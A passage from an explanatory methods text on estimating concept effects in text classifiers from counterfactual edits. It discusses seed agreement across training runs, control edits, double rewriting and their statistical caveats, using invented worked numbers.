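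Low accuracy isn't conclusive either, because a simple detector may miss a complicated difference and a small sample may not be enough to train it.

### Agreement between training runs

If predictions on unfamiliar inputs depend on the random seed, classifiers trained with different seeds should disagree more about them. A researcher can fine-tune the same model several times, apply the same edits, and compare the concept effects. In this invented example, both sets of edits have an average effect of 0.15:

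| Edits | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Garbled | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The average hides the fact that the second effect depends heavily on which run the researcher happened to study.

Results from Hase and colleagues indirectly support the idea that the seed matters less when the inputs are familiar. They removed words chosen by eight attribution methods from texts in five datasets and measured how much confidence classifiers lost. In 39 of 40 comparisons, the confidence intervals were narrower for classifiers trained on incomplete texts. This isn't a clean test, because the average loss of confidence was usually smaller too, and the intervals reflect variation between texts as well as between seeds.

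Some disagreement is normal even on ordinary text, so the spread for edits needs a baseline. Pairs of similar original reviews with different concept values could provide one, though they are hard to match closely.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement because all the runs share the same pretrained model and training data. They can all learn that "horror" suggests a negative review and respond to an edited horror review in the same misleading way. The check also requires retraining, which rules it out for most commercial models. Its results describe a family of models, but someone auditing a deployed classifier needs to know about that specific classifier.

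### Control edits

Control edits measure how much the editing process itself changes the studied model's output. For each original, the researcher makes a second edit of the same kind and size that leaves the concept unchanged. If GPT-4o rewrites a complaint about a rude waiter to make him friendly, the control could be a GPT-4o rewrite in which he is still rude. A word-swapping method needs controls that replace the same number of words in similar positions.

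Suppose the average probability of a positive review is 0.80 for the originals, 0.86 for the controls and 0.95 for the concept edits. The concept edits raise it by 0.15, and the controls raise it by 0.06. If $\tau$ is the concept effect, $a_c$ the artefact in the concept edits and $a_n$ the artefact in the neutral ones, then:

$$0.15 - 0.06 = (\tau + a_c) - a_n = \tau + (a_c - a_n)$$

Subtracting therefore gives the right effect, 0.09, if the two artefacts are equal on average.

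The result is easiest to defend as a comparison of two rewrites. If GPT-4o made the same incidental changes in both, 0.95 − 0.86 is the effect of a friendly waiter in text written in GPT-4o's style. Applying that figure to the original wording requires the artefact and the concept to add up without interacting, which depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, the three averages are 1.39, 1.82 and 2.94, and the difference between the rewrites is 1.13. Adding that to the originals' 1.39 gives 2.52, or a probability of 0.925. The effect on the originals would then be 0.125 instead of 0.09. (This treats the averages as if they were one text. With real data, the calculation should be done for each text.)

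Reber and colleagues propose a closely related method, double rewriting, in which the control is a rewrite of the rewrite that restores the original concept. In one example, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" when told only to change whether the review started with a vowel. The second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend", so the unintended change to "ex-girlfriend" was in both rewrites and couldn't explain a difference between them.

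They also tested the method on a sentiment classifier by rewriting film reviews to change their length, which should hardly affect the predicted sentiment. They selected the reviews to create progressively stronger correlations between length and positive sentiment. As the correlation grew, the estimate from single rewrites stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the estimate from double rewrites remained stable.

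Neither kind of control removes an artefact that occurs on only one side of the comparison. GPT-4o made a negative review positive by changing "the worst movie" to "the best movie", but left the statement that the reviewer "gave this movie a 2 instead of a 1", so the positive version contradicts itself. Neither a control that keeps the review negative nor a second rewrite that restored "worst" would contain this contradiction. Subtraction would therefore leave its effect in the estimate.

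The opposite error occurs when a control changes the concept slightly. If a control describes the rude waiter as "a little brusque", part of the 0.06 comes from the change in his behaviour, and subtracting all of it makes the estimated concept effect too small. To check for this, readers who don't know which edits are controls can rate the waiter's friendliness in the originals and controls.

The direction of the changes also matters. If half the controls raise the output by 0.06 and half lower it by 0.06, their average effect is zero, so nothing needs to be subtracted from the average concept effect. Averaging the absolute changes would give 0.06 and wrongly suggest a correction. The size of the changes still shows how noisy the estimate is for a single text.

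Subtraction also adds sampling error. If the averages of 0.15 and 0.06 each have a standard error of 0.02 and their errors are independent, the difference of 0.09 has a standard error of about 0.028 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.035 to 0.145. Making both edits to the same original texts and taking the difference for each text usually narrows the interval.

Researchers who are unsure whether the artefacts are equal can report a range. If the artefact in the concept edits could be between half and twice the 0.06 in the controls, the concept effect is between 0.03 and 0.12, before allowing for sampling error.
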